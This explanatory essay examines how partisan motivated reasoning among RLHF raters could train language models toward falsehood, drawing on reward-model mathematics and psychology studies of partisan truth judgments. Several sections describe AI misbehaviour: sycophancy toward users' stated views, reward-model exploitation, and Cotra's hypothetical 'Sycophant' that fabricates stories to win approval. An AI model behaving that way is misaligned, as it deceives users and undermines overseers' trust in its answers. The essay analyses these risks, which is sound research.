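# Motivated reasoning among human raters as a source of learned untruthfulness

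## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or usefulness. It can also pass on other influences on the raters' judgments, including their politics.

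Suppose a user asks a chatbot why Hillary Clinton went to jail, which she did not. One answer corrects the user, and another accepts the premise and offers a reason. A rater, meaning any person whose judgment of the answers goes into training, picks one of the two. The question comes from guidelines that OpenAI wrote for people judging InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reproduces the guidelines, under which a good answer refutes the premise. A rater who is sure that Clinton belongs in prison may still pick the answer that accepts the premise, and the record of that choice looks like any other.

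### From a choice to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first take a model that only continues text and teach it to answer questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against that reward model.

For InstructGPT, the first step used about 13,000 prompts with example answers, most of them written by contractors. In the second step, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model scored the answers in place of raters, so the preferences raters expressed on one set of questions also shaped answers to questions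 that no rater saw.

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and puts out a single number, *r(x, y)*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, turns the difference between two such scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

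Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. In practice it minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the first formula. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Only the differences matter, so a score has no absolute meaning and certainly does not measure truth. It represents whatever aspects of an answer the raters were using when they chose.

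If six in ten raters pick the false answer to the Clinton question, the score gap that best fits their choices on that pair alone is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in favour of the false answer, whatever their reasons for picking it.

In the final step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward higher scores. The core of the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximized is

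$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts and answers. Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood before this step, and β (0.02 for InstructGPT) sets the price of drifting away from it. The penalty exists because a reward model is only a proxy, and a language model pushed too hard against it will find answers that score well for bad reasons. It restrains every kind of change, though, and gives true answers no special protection.

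This step has several variants. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta at first relied on rejection sampling, in which the language model produced several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the developers trained the language model on the highest-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization, another popular technique, trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers that raters compared, without a separate reward model. If raters favor falsehoods that suit their beliefs, any of these methods could pass that preference on to the language model.

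### Who rates, and on what instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. OpenAI had screened candidates partly on whether they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, including political ones, and which answers were better. None of the published criteria tested whether a candidate could set politics aside when judging a fact. Raters in the final team agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. With that much ordinary disagreement, a politically motivated choice would be hard to spot by eye.

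The instructions raters receive matter as much as the raters themselves. OpenAI asked raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first while it was collecting training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The excerpt with the Clinton example belongs to those evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from choices made under a rule that ranked truth lower than the published guidelines suggest. Raters also had to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters could guess wrong.

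Political questions were probably a small part of this data. About 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model were requests for opinionated content, and about 7% involved sensitive content, a category much wider than politics.

For Llama 2, Meta instead had raters write a prompt, choose between two answers to it, and say how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons. This is author-coupled rating, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and it puts the rater in the user's position. Ordinary users also supply ratings. Lambert describes preference data as coming from a mixture of paid work and consumer use, with professional workforces producing the datasets for the most popular models. He lists as an open question whether these workers, when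 told to apply a given set of preferences, follow the instructions or "their innate values".

### How much human ratings still count

Human choices are no longer the only workable source of reward for this kind of training. For mathematics and code, developers use verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing an answer with a known solution or testing a program. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as explicit criteria that a language model judge assesses one by one and combines into a score, an arrangement that depends heavily on the judge's quality. AI systems also produce preference labels directly.

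The automatic checks need tasks with a clear ground truth, as *RubricHub* (2026) notes, so they do not transfer easily to open-ended questions. Many contested political questions have a true answer, but a user who raises one usually gets several paragraphs in reply, and no simple test can pass or fail them. For domains without verifiable rewards, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference judgments and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision.

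The leading companies mostly keep secret how they divide the work between people and machines. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-generated preference data about as good as human data, but that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". He estimates that even a smaller data contract costs around $500,000. It seems that the companies no longer rely only on human ratings but still use them substantially. Nobody outside the companies can say what percentage of the ratings come from people.

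Human preferences can also shape a reward that looks automatic. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each research question, and rewards it when the rubric ranks reports as people did. Adding a quality score from an AI judge slightly improved accuracy, but the human preferences remained the main signal. If the people behind such a dataset favoured claims that suited their own views, the rubrics could reproduce that bias even though no human does the scoring.

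### Why a rater might choose the false answer

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the conclusion a person wants to reach. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined the motive broadly as any wish or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task. She distinguished the goal of being accurate from directional goals, which favour a particular answer. People with a directional goal search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and they draw it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that a different goal would have led them to search differently.

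In politics, the goal of motivated reasoning often concerns group membership. Some factual beliefs, such as those about climate change or gun laws, have come to signal that a person belongs to a group. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argues that people credit or dismiss evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark them as members. He adds that this can be rational for the individual, because one citizen's opinion on the climate has no meaningful effect on the climate but may well affect that citizen's standing with friends. This kind of motivated reasoning is called identity-protective cognition, which Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, defines as a tendency to credit and dismiss evidence in patterns that reflect the beliefs dominant in one's group.

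A rater who picks the answer that plays along with the Clinton question might be doing this. But the same click has at least four possible explanations:

- **Self-agreement.** The rater believes that Clinton went to jail, or would like to, and favours the answer that matches. The user's opinion plays no part, and the rater would choose the same way if the question had come from a Clinton supporter.
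- **User-agreement.** The rater may know that the claim is false, and may even have voted for Clinton, but expects the person asking to be happier with an answer that goes along. An instruction to infer the user's intent and put helpfulness first makes this choice easy to defend.
- **Honest ignorance.** The rater does not know whether Clinton went to jail and has no stake in the matter. This must be common when people rate questions about the politics of countries they do not live in.
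- **Persuasive or polished writing.** The false answer is longer, better organized or more confident. Length and formatting are among the known biases of preference data that Lambert lists.

Raters engage in motivated reasoning, in the strict sense, only when they favor answers that agree with their own views. A rater who favors an answer to please the user also has a motive, but it may not affect what the rater believes is true. Ignorance and good prose can mislead even raters who want only the right answer.

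Self-agreement can also arise without any motive. Kunda reports that the main criticism of early research on motivated reasoning was that people might reach self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions looked more plausible given their existing beliefs. A rater who has read for years that Clinton was convicted will find the false answer more credible, whatever the rater feels about her. Kahan replies that identity may cause both the earlier belief and the slanted reading of new evidence, so that the two occur together without one causing the other. A single rating cannot show which account is right. The label is the same either way, so the cause makes no difference to the reward model, but it does affect the remedy. Better information should help a rater who is merely misinformed, but Kahan argues that it is not enough where identity is at stake. He adds that the people most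 skilled at avoiding scientific misconceptions are also the most polarized.

The explanations can also combine. If people need a respectable justification before they accept what they want to believe, a fluent false answer provides one. Partisans might therefore vote for a well-argued partisan lie more often than for a crude one.

### One falsehood for everyone, or one for each user

Self-agreement and user-agreement teach a model different things because the standard reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater. It can therefore learn only how the pool of raters chose on average.

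Suppose half the raters pick a political falsehood over the true answer 70% of the time, because it suits their side, and the other half pick it 30% of the time. The average is 50%, so the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers is zero. The biases cancel, but the true answer has no advantage either. If three quarters of the raters belong to the first group, the average rises to 60% and the falsehood gains the same 0.41 points as before. Training on that reward pushes the model to give the false answer to everyone, whatever their politics. The result is one-sided learned falsehood, in which the model repeats the myth of whichever group dominated the rating.

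The user's beliefs often appear in the prompt, so a reward model can learn to score an answer higher when it matches what the user has just said. Raters of both parties who reward such matches push the model toward agreeing with the user, and balancing the pool by party therefore does not cancel their influence. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreement with the user's stated or implied view ahead of accuracy or sound judgment. A sycophantic model would tell Clinton's critics that she went to jail and her supporters that she did not.

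Raters who write their own prompts may reveal their beliefs in them. If they also prefer responses that support their own side, the reward model can learn to favor agreement with the user, which can make the language model sycophantic.

### Early statements of the worry

Concern about biased human judges predates the chatbots. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that any plan to train AI on human answers depends on the quality of those answers, an empirical question for psychologists as much as for engineers. They listed cognitive and ethical biases, including in-group bias, separately from lack of knowledge and limited reasoning ability. They also warned that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Such a system could mislead people without intending to.

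Much of Irving and Askell's essay concerns debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner. They expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge would reach conclusions beyond their unaided ability, while a judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it was wrong, so the AI systems would win by exploiting that bias. Irving and Askell did not know whether ordinary people are strong enough judges, and they proposed finding out through experiments with human debaters in place of machines.

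*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares the trainer of a powerful model to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave, and may hire a "Sycophant", who does whatever wins approval, instead of a "Saint", who wants to help. Cotra's Sycophant may do more than echo a user's opinions, since it will do anything that looks good to an evaluator. One of her examples is a journalism model that fabricates outrageous stories because readers reward them. Her evaluators err mainly because they are fallible and bad behaviour can look good on the surface. A partisan rater poses a different problem, because they may be shown the correct answer and still prefer the other one.

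Cotra also described a disagreement that is especially relevant to political questions. Optimists thought that rewarding honest answers where people can check them was reasonably likely to produce a model that stays honest where people are confused or mistaken. Pessimists doubted that training would produce such a model so easily. Developers now use automatic checks to reward answers in mathematics and code, and preferences and rubrics for much of the rest, so it matters in practice whether honesty carries over from the first kind of question to the second.

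## How much partisanship shifts judgments of true and false claims

Most of what psychologists know about partisan judgments of truth comes from experiments with news headlines. Researchers ask Democrats and Republicans to judge the accuracy of true and false headlines, some favouring each party. Because the researchers vary a headline's truth and its politics separately, they can measure how much each affects people's judgments. The participants don't rate chatbots, but one would want to know the same thing about a rater facing the Clinton question.

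### Two ways to believe a false headline

A person who believes a false headline may be poor at telling true from false, or may accept headlines of that kind too easily. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each headline seems more or less plausible to a reader, and that the reader answers "true" whenever its plausibility passes a threshold. It also assumes that plausibility follows one bell curve for true headlines and another for false ones. The curves overlap, but true headlines seem more plausible on average.

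Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, use this theory to define the two quantities. Truth sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. Partisan bias is the difference between the threshold a reader applies to uncongenial headlines and the lower one the same reader applies to congenial headlines. Both come from two simple proportions, the share of true headlines a reader accepts (*H*) and the share of false ones (*F*):

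$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here *c* is the threshold, and *z* converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose a Republican accepts 84% of the true headlines that favour Republicans and 50% of the false ones. Truth sensitivity is 1 − 0 = 1, and the threshold is −0.5. The same person accepts 50% of the true headlines that favour Democrats and 16% of the false ones. Truth sensitivity is again 1, but the threshold is now +0.5. This person tells true headlines from false ones equally well on both sides and has a partisan bias of 1.

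The reader also believes a falsehood from the Republican side exactly as often as a truth from the Democratic side, namely half the time. The formulas explain why. If truth sensitivity is the same for both kinds of headline, then

$$z(F_{\text{congenial}}) - z(H_{\text{uncongenial}}) = \text{partisan bias} - d'$$

When people's partisan bias is larger than their truth sensitivity, they accept false claims that suit their politics more often than true claims that don't. It is hard to tell whether this happens from either measure alone.

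### Doubt about the other side's news

The results of the largest review of the subject are fairly reassuring. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference by the usual conventions, and 298 of the 303 effects were in the same direction. Where individual ratings were available, about 80% of participants rated true news higher than false news on average.

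In 31 samples from 14 papers, researchers recorded whether each headline suited the participant's politics. Whether it did made no significant difference to discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false news, but considerably affected scepticism.

Pfänder and Altay build their scepticism score from two errors. The error on true news is the distance between the average rating and full acceptance, and the error on false news is the distance from full rejection. The score is the first error minus the second. If participants accept 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, the errors are 50 and 20 points, and the score is +30. If they accept 80% and 50%, the errors are 20 and 50 points, and the score is −30. Discernment is 30 points in both cases. The score is a rough substitute for the threshold *c* in studies that report only averages.

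The score was −0.20 standard deviations for congenial headlines, which is not significantly different from zero, and +0.58 for uncongenial ones, a gap of 0.78. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too skeptical of news they disagree with, but not especially gullible about news they agree with.

The gap itself seems more secure than this way of dividing it, because the zero point of the score depends on which headlines researchers choose and how they ask about them. Most of the studies took their false headlines from fact-checking sites. In three papers that collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, participants erred towards believing too much. Average scepticism also varied with the answer scale. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale and almost zero in studies with a seven-point scale.

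The figure of 0.78 is also larger than the shift in ratings. If readers mark down every uncongenial headline by the same amount, their error on true news grows by that amount and their error on false news shrinks by it, so the score moves twice as far as the ratings do. Participants therefore rated uncongenial headlines about 0.39 standard deviations lower, roughly a third of the effect of truth. On these averages, they still seem to have found a true headline from the other side clearly more credible than a false one from their own.

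A second review reached similar conclusions from individual answers. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, combined 256,337 judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. Participants classified about 68% of headlines correctly, and their estimated truth sensitivity was 1.19. A closer fit between a headline and their politics made them more inclined to answer "true" (a coefficient of 0.29) but had no credible effect on truth sensitivity. The coefficient is based on a graded scale from strongly uncongenial to strongly congenial, so it is not directly comparable with a gap between two thresholds. The two reviews draw on the same research literature and probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be.

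### When politics outweighs truth

Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, found nearly the reverse. Before the 2020 presidential election, they showed real and fake headlines about Donald Trump to two census-matched samples of American adults, using one of about 630 people to develop hypotheses and one of about 1,100 to test them. In the larger sample, Trump's supporters and opponents rated how likely each headline was to be true on a five-point scale. They rated headlines that suited their view of Trump 1.17 points higher than those that did not, but real headlines only 0.51 points higher than fake ones. On average, participants thought fake headlines that suited their view were more likely to be true than real headlines that did not.

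Schwalbe and colleagues also reanalysed their data with signal detection theory, counting a rating of three or more as "true". Truth sensitivity, or how well participants distinguished true headlines from false ones, was 0.34. The thresholds for accepting congenial and uncongenial headlines differed by about 0.70. Someone with these average scores would accept about 57% of false congenial headlines and 43% of true uncongenial ones. Each participant judged only eight political headlines, and the standard correction for small numbers pulls both estimates towards zero, so their relative size is more informative than their absolute size.

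Gawronski and colleagues found a strong partisan bias in all four of their experiments, which had 2,423 participants in total. Self-identified Democrats and Republicans each read 60 headlines, 15 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. In the fourth experiment, participants who judged accuracy had a truth sensitivity of 0.58 for congenial headlines and 0.55 for uncongenial ones, with thresholds of −0.23 and +0.57. Converted to percentages, these averages correspond to accepting 70% of congenial truths, 48% of congenial falsehoods, 38% of uncongenial truths and 20% of uncongenial falsehoods. Here too, the typical participant believed the other side's true headlines less often than their own side's false ones.

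| | False headlines | Effect of truth | Effect of political fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfänder and Altay | Mostly real ones, from fact-checkers | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Gawronski and colleagues, fourth experiment | Real ones, from fact-checkers, chosen as clearly partisan | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Schwalbe and colleagues, larger sample | Invented, all about Trump | 0.34 | 0.70 |

The figures are all in standard deviations, although the first row comes from average ratings and the other two from yes-or-no judgments.

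In Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, senior researcher Geoffrey Cohen attributes the contrast with earlier work to differences in method. His group invented its fake headlines, while earlier researchers used existing ones. It left out the names of news sources, which can give a false story away, and told participants that the study concerned memory and communication, so they did not know the researchers were testing their judgment of news.

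In the smaller sample, participants rated real headlines 0.84 points above far-fetched fakes, such as a story that Trump had beaten a chess grandmaster, but only 0.14 points above more believable ones. The size of this "effect of truth" therefore depends as much on the headlines as on the participants, and with sufficiently plausible fakes it would fall to almost nothing for any group of readers.

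Invented claims and disguised questions cannot be the whole explanation, because Gawronski and colleagues used falsehoods that had really circulated and asked openly whether each one was true. They did leave out the sources, and the two reviews disagree on how much that matters. Sultan and colleagues found distinctly higher truth sensitivity (by 0.44) when the source appeared with the headline, while Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference.

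The partisanship of the headlines probably explains much of the rest. In a pilot study, Gawronski and colleagues asked people from both camps how strongly each headline favoured one party and dropped any that either camp found too neutral, which should raise partisan bias. They also dropped true headlines that seemed too widely known, which should lower truth sensitivity. Schwalbe and colleagues used headlines about one extremely divisive politician and grouped participants by their stance on him. When they regrouped the same people by party, the effect of political fit fell from 0.97 to 0.82 standard deviations.

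So the relative influence of truth and politics on people's judgments varies. Truth seems to matter much more than politics for the headlines psychologists usually test, but less than politics when the subject is strongly partisan and the reader has few other clues. A rater would meet the second situation less often, but it is the one that matters for the Clinton question.

In all these studies, partisan bias affected people's rejection of true claims at least as much as their acceptance of false ones. Schwalbe and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect of political fit on real headlines (1.27 points) than on fake ones (1.07). A study that tested people only on false claims would miss the bias in how they judge true ones.

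### Skill and confidence

Gawronski and colleagues found almost no relation between how well people recognize false news and how partisan they are in judging it. Across their experiments, the correlation between truth sensitivity and partisan bias ranged from about zero to 0.17. Where it was not zero, more discerning people were mostly slightly more biased. Partisan bias also predicted belief in congenial falsehoods much better than truth sensitivity did. To avoid circularity, they measured bias on half of the headlines and belief in falsehoods on the other half.

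In the second experiment, some participants had seven seconds to give their first reaction, while others had unlimited time and were instructed to read carefully. Those with unlimited time told true from false slightly better, but their partisan bias was about the same.

The evidence on reasoning ability is less settled. Sultan and colleagues found that people who scored well on a short test of analytical thinking had considerably higher truth sensitivity, but also leaned somewhat more towards congenial headlines. They advise caution about the second result because the effect is small and several large studies did not find it. Schwalbe and colleagues found the same pattern, with a gap between thresholds of about 0.8 among high scorers and 0.6 among low scorers. Both results fit Kahan's point about skill and polarization, but neither study shows that better reasoning causes the bias.

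Confidence is also a poor guide to whether someone is unbiased. In the first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, 77% of participants rated themselves above average at recognizing made-up news. The more confident participants were better at distinguishing true from false but also more partisan. Schwalbe and colleagues report that one of the best predictors of bias was believing that one's own political side was more objective than the other.

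### Are left and right equally biased?

Developers need to know whether one party's supporters are much more biased raters than the other's. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants to compare liberals and conservatives. Participants counted as biased if they judged otherwise identical information more favourably when it supported their politics. An experimenter might give two groups the same study with opposite results and ask how good its methods are. The average bias was a correlation of 0.245, or about half a standard deviation. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, which was not a significant difference.

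Baron and Jost argued in *False Equivalence* (2019) that the selection of studies favoured finding equal bias among liberals and conservatives, that the experiments measured rational updating from different prior beliefs instead of bias, and that social psychology tends to treat the two sides as more alike than they are. Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the studies covered a wide variety of issues central to political conflict and compared the two sides fairly. They added that most scientists and laypeople would regard the behaviour in these studies as bias.

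The objection about prior beliefs concerns the cause of the pattern and would apply equally to both parties. The objection about selection is harder to dismiss. An average over 51 experiments can show that liberals and conservatives react similarly to the issues psychologists happened to choose, but other issues could give a different result. Ditto and colleagues themselves urge researchers not to generalize broadly about the two sides without considering time and context.

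Studies of news headlines mostly support the view that partisan bias is symmetric. Sultan and colleagues found no credible difference between Democrats and Republicans in how strongly a headline's fit with their politics affected their judgments. In the larger sample of Schwalbe and colleagues, Trump's supporters and opponents were equally prone to believe false headlines that suited their politics over true ones that did not, with an effect of 0.46 standard deviations in each group. In the smaller sample, this tendency was stronger among opponents. In decisions about whether to share a headline, supporters were more biased than opponents in the larger sample, and the two groups differed little in the smaller one.

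Sultan and colleagues found substantially lower truth sensitivity among Republicans, with an effect of 0.42 against an overall average of 1.19. Part of such a difference can come from the test itself. If every true headline favoured Democrats and every false one favoured Republicans, a Democrat with the truth sensitivity and bias of the earlier example would accept 84% of the true headlines and 16% of the false ones. A Republican with the same sensitivity and strength of bias would accept 50% of each, and so would look unable to tell them apart.

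Real sets are less extreme, but *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* acknowledges that its larger set contained more false news favourable to Republicans. The difference between the parties persisted with a balanced set. Sultan and colleagues also included political fit in the same model as party, which should remove much of the distortion. American Republicans in these samples were therefore probably really somewhat worse at recognizing false headlines, though no more partisan in the narrower sense. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the two parties' supporters may live in different information environments.

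### From headlines to chatbot answers

Participants in headline studies judge one headline at a time, but a rater compares two answers. A rater who doubts all news will doubt both answers and still have to pick one, so general distrust does not determine the choice. Partisan bias can change the choice only when one answer suits the rater's politics better than the other. Trusting the congenial answer too much then has the same effect as trusting the uncongenial one too little, so the debate about gullibility and excessive doubt matters less for ratings than for public education.

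The question raters are asked may matter more. When Gawronski and colleagues asked some participants whether they would share a headline instead of whether it was true, its truth had practically no influence on their answers. In the fourth experiment, truth sensitivity was 0.05 for congenial headlines and 0.01 for uncongenial ones, while partisan bias was 0.88. Among other participants, who had to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it, partisan bias in sharing was much smaller, at 0.48, but truth sensitivity was barely higher.

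Judging which answer is better falls somewhere between judging accuracy and deciding what to share. InstructGPT's raters had to put helpfulness first, so figures from people judging only accuracy may understate how much politics influences such ratings. Figures from sharing could overstate it, because people share stories in front of friends but usually rate answers in private.

Chatbot answers also differ in length from the items used in some studies. *A New Approach to Measuring Belief in Misinfo* criticizes studies that show only a headline or opening lines, because online readers can normally open the full article and a headline offers limited clues. A chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, with reasons and sources that could expose a falsehood to a careful rater or give a partisan one grounds for accepting it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*,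 a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, describes evidence that conservatives and liberals each find misinformation more accurate when it comes from a source on their own side. Raters might respond similarly to an answer that cites Fox News or the *New York Times*.

Comparing two answers can also alert the rater to a dispute. If one answer says that Clinton went to jail and the other says that she did not, the rater knows that at least one is wrong and may look the matter up. Participants in headline studies usually see no such contradiction, and those studies were not designed to test whether seeing one would make raters more careful or simply make the partisan choice more obvious.

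Finally, the participants are not a sample of raters. The experiments that Sultan and colleagues combined were all American, while many of InstructGPT's raters were not. A contractor in Manila might show a comparable bias only on questions about Philippine politics. The analysis also left out political independents, and almost all of the studies showed equal numbers of true and false headlines, whereas political falsehoods are probably much rarer in a rater's queue.

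## Whether the shift comes from motivation, prior belief or insincere answers

Headline studies show that people's answers lean towards their own side, but they don't show why. People may want a claim to be true, or their earlier beliefs may make it look likely. Or they may know it is false and endorse it anyway to show support for a party, which political scientists call expressive responding. Any of the three could lead a rater to pick the answer in which Clinton is jailed.

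### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known experiment on the first explanation comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it carefully. Each participant also saw a small table of invented results. One version concerned a new cream for skin rashes:

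| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or to get worse, than people who did not. The right method is to compare rates. About 75% of the users got better, against 84% of the others, so the cream did harm. Comparing raw counts wrongly suggests that the cream works, because many more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107).

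A second group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the data showed that the cream worked. Two more groups saw the four numbers as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for a fall and a rise in crime. The headings were again swapped between the two groups, which reversed the result. The arithmetic was the same in all four tables, so only the subject could explain why people read one table better than another.

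Most people (59%) answered wrongly. When the table was about a skin cream, numeracy helped and politics made no meaningful difference. Three quarters of the most numerate tenth got it right. When the table was about a gun ban, only 57% of that tenth did, and the errors followed party lines. Partisans were more likely to read the gun-ban table correctly when the data favoured their side than when it contradicted their side. Kahan and colleagues estimated this gap at 25 percentage points among people with three correct answers on the numeracy test and 45 points among people with seven.

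Kahan and colleagues explain this by identity-protective cognition. A first glance at the table suggests the wrong conclusion. Readers stop there if that conclusion suits their politics, however skilled they are. Those who find it unwelcome look harder for another interpretation, but only numerate readers are likely to find one. Skill therefore mainly helps people reach conclusions they like, and the most skilled partisans end up furthest apart. This went against the idea that the public disagrees about such facts because it understands science poorly.

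The estimate behind this last claim is not very precise. The gap grew by 20 points from low to high numeracy, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could have been as small as 4 points.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later researchers have mostly replicated the partisan bias, but usually not its increase with numerical ability. The most thorough replication attempt is by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Kahan had argued that earlier replications might have failed because they used small convenience samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel would meet this objection. They kept the original numbers and used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal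 immigration, police accountability and taxes.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate participants did better whether or not the result suited them, and the bias was about the same size at every level of numeracy. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was smaller among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), although the relation between numeracy and bias was not statistically significant.

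Other results point in a similar direction. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication with 3,000 people. They found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, according to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024). *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gun ban with a stricter immigration policy and tested 746 people, mostly British. It found the political bias but no extra polarization among more numerate people, though its sample was less than half the planned size. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire and colleagues, 2022) used tables about the pandemic and found no political bias among 1,114 Democrats and Republicans.

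Connor and colleagues list four successful replications before theirs, including one by Kahan and a co-author of the original study and one by an Australian team that asked about climate change. Stagnaro and colleagues count the Australian study as the only independent success, against six failures and three mixed results, including Persson and colleagues' study among the mixed ones.

Some of the failures to replicate are also weak evidence. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, had only 55 participants. In emails that appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan complained to them about the word "failed", and one of them agreed that they had not failed to replicate any specific study and could have used a larger sample with more conservatives. The objection about sample size does not apply to Stagnaro and colleagues, who had twice as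 many participants as the original experiment.

Surveys support Kahan's point that the most skilled partisans are also the most polarized. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, tested whether biased processing explains this. Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true, then saw a "true" or "false" signal that they knew was right two thirds of the time, and later estimated the probabilities again. Tappin and colleagues compared these second estimates with what the laws of probability implied, given each person's first estimates and the signals. People who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking came closer to that benchmark and showed little sign of deviating more in favour of their party.

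The answer may depend on the topic. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave a difficult news quiz to broadly representative samples in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. People with higher cognitive ability were better at giving correct answers that went against their own positions, and they were no more or less biased overall. But on science and public health, bias increased with education, apparently because educated people held stronger opinions on those questions. This claim is narrower than the original one and seems easier to believe.

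After the failed replications, a company choosing raters has no strong reason to fear that numerate raters will generally be more partisan. They will probably make fewer mistakes, but their skill will not make them neutral.

### Why prior beliefs are hard to rule out

The 9-point bias has held up much better, but it does not necessarily come from people wanting a particular conclusion. People who start with different beliefs can judge the same evidence differently while following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

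Suppose a study concludes that gun bans reduce crime. Ann and Bob each think there is a 50% chance that the study is sound, in which case its conclusion is right, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, in which case its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. Ann is 80% sure beforehand that bans reduce crime, and Bob only 20% sure. Once they have read the conclusion, the probability that the study is sound should be

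$$\text{Ann: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 62\% \qquad\quad \text{Bob: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

Ann thinks the study is probably good, and Bob thinks it is probably bad. They could disagree this way without caring about guns. Sound studies are more likely to reach true conclusions, so Bob has reason to doubt a study whose conclusion looks false to him. The study also raises Ann's belief that bans reduce crime from 80% to 92%, and Bob's from 20% to 43%. A researcher who asked them only about the study's quality would see two partisans defending their sides, and would miss that their beliefs had moved closer together.

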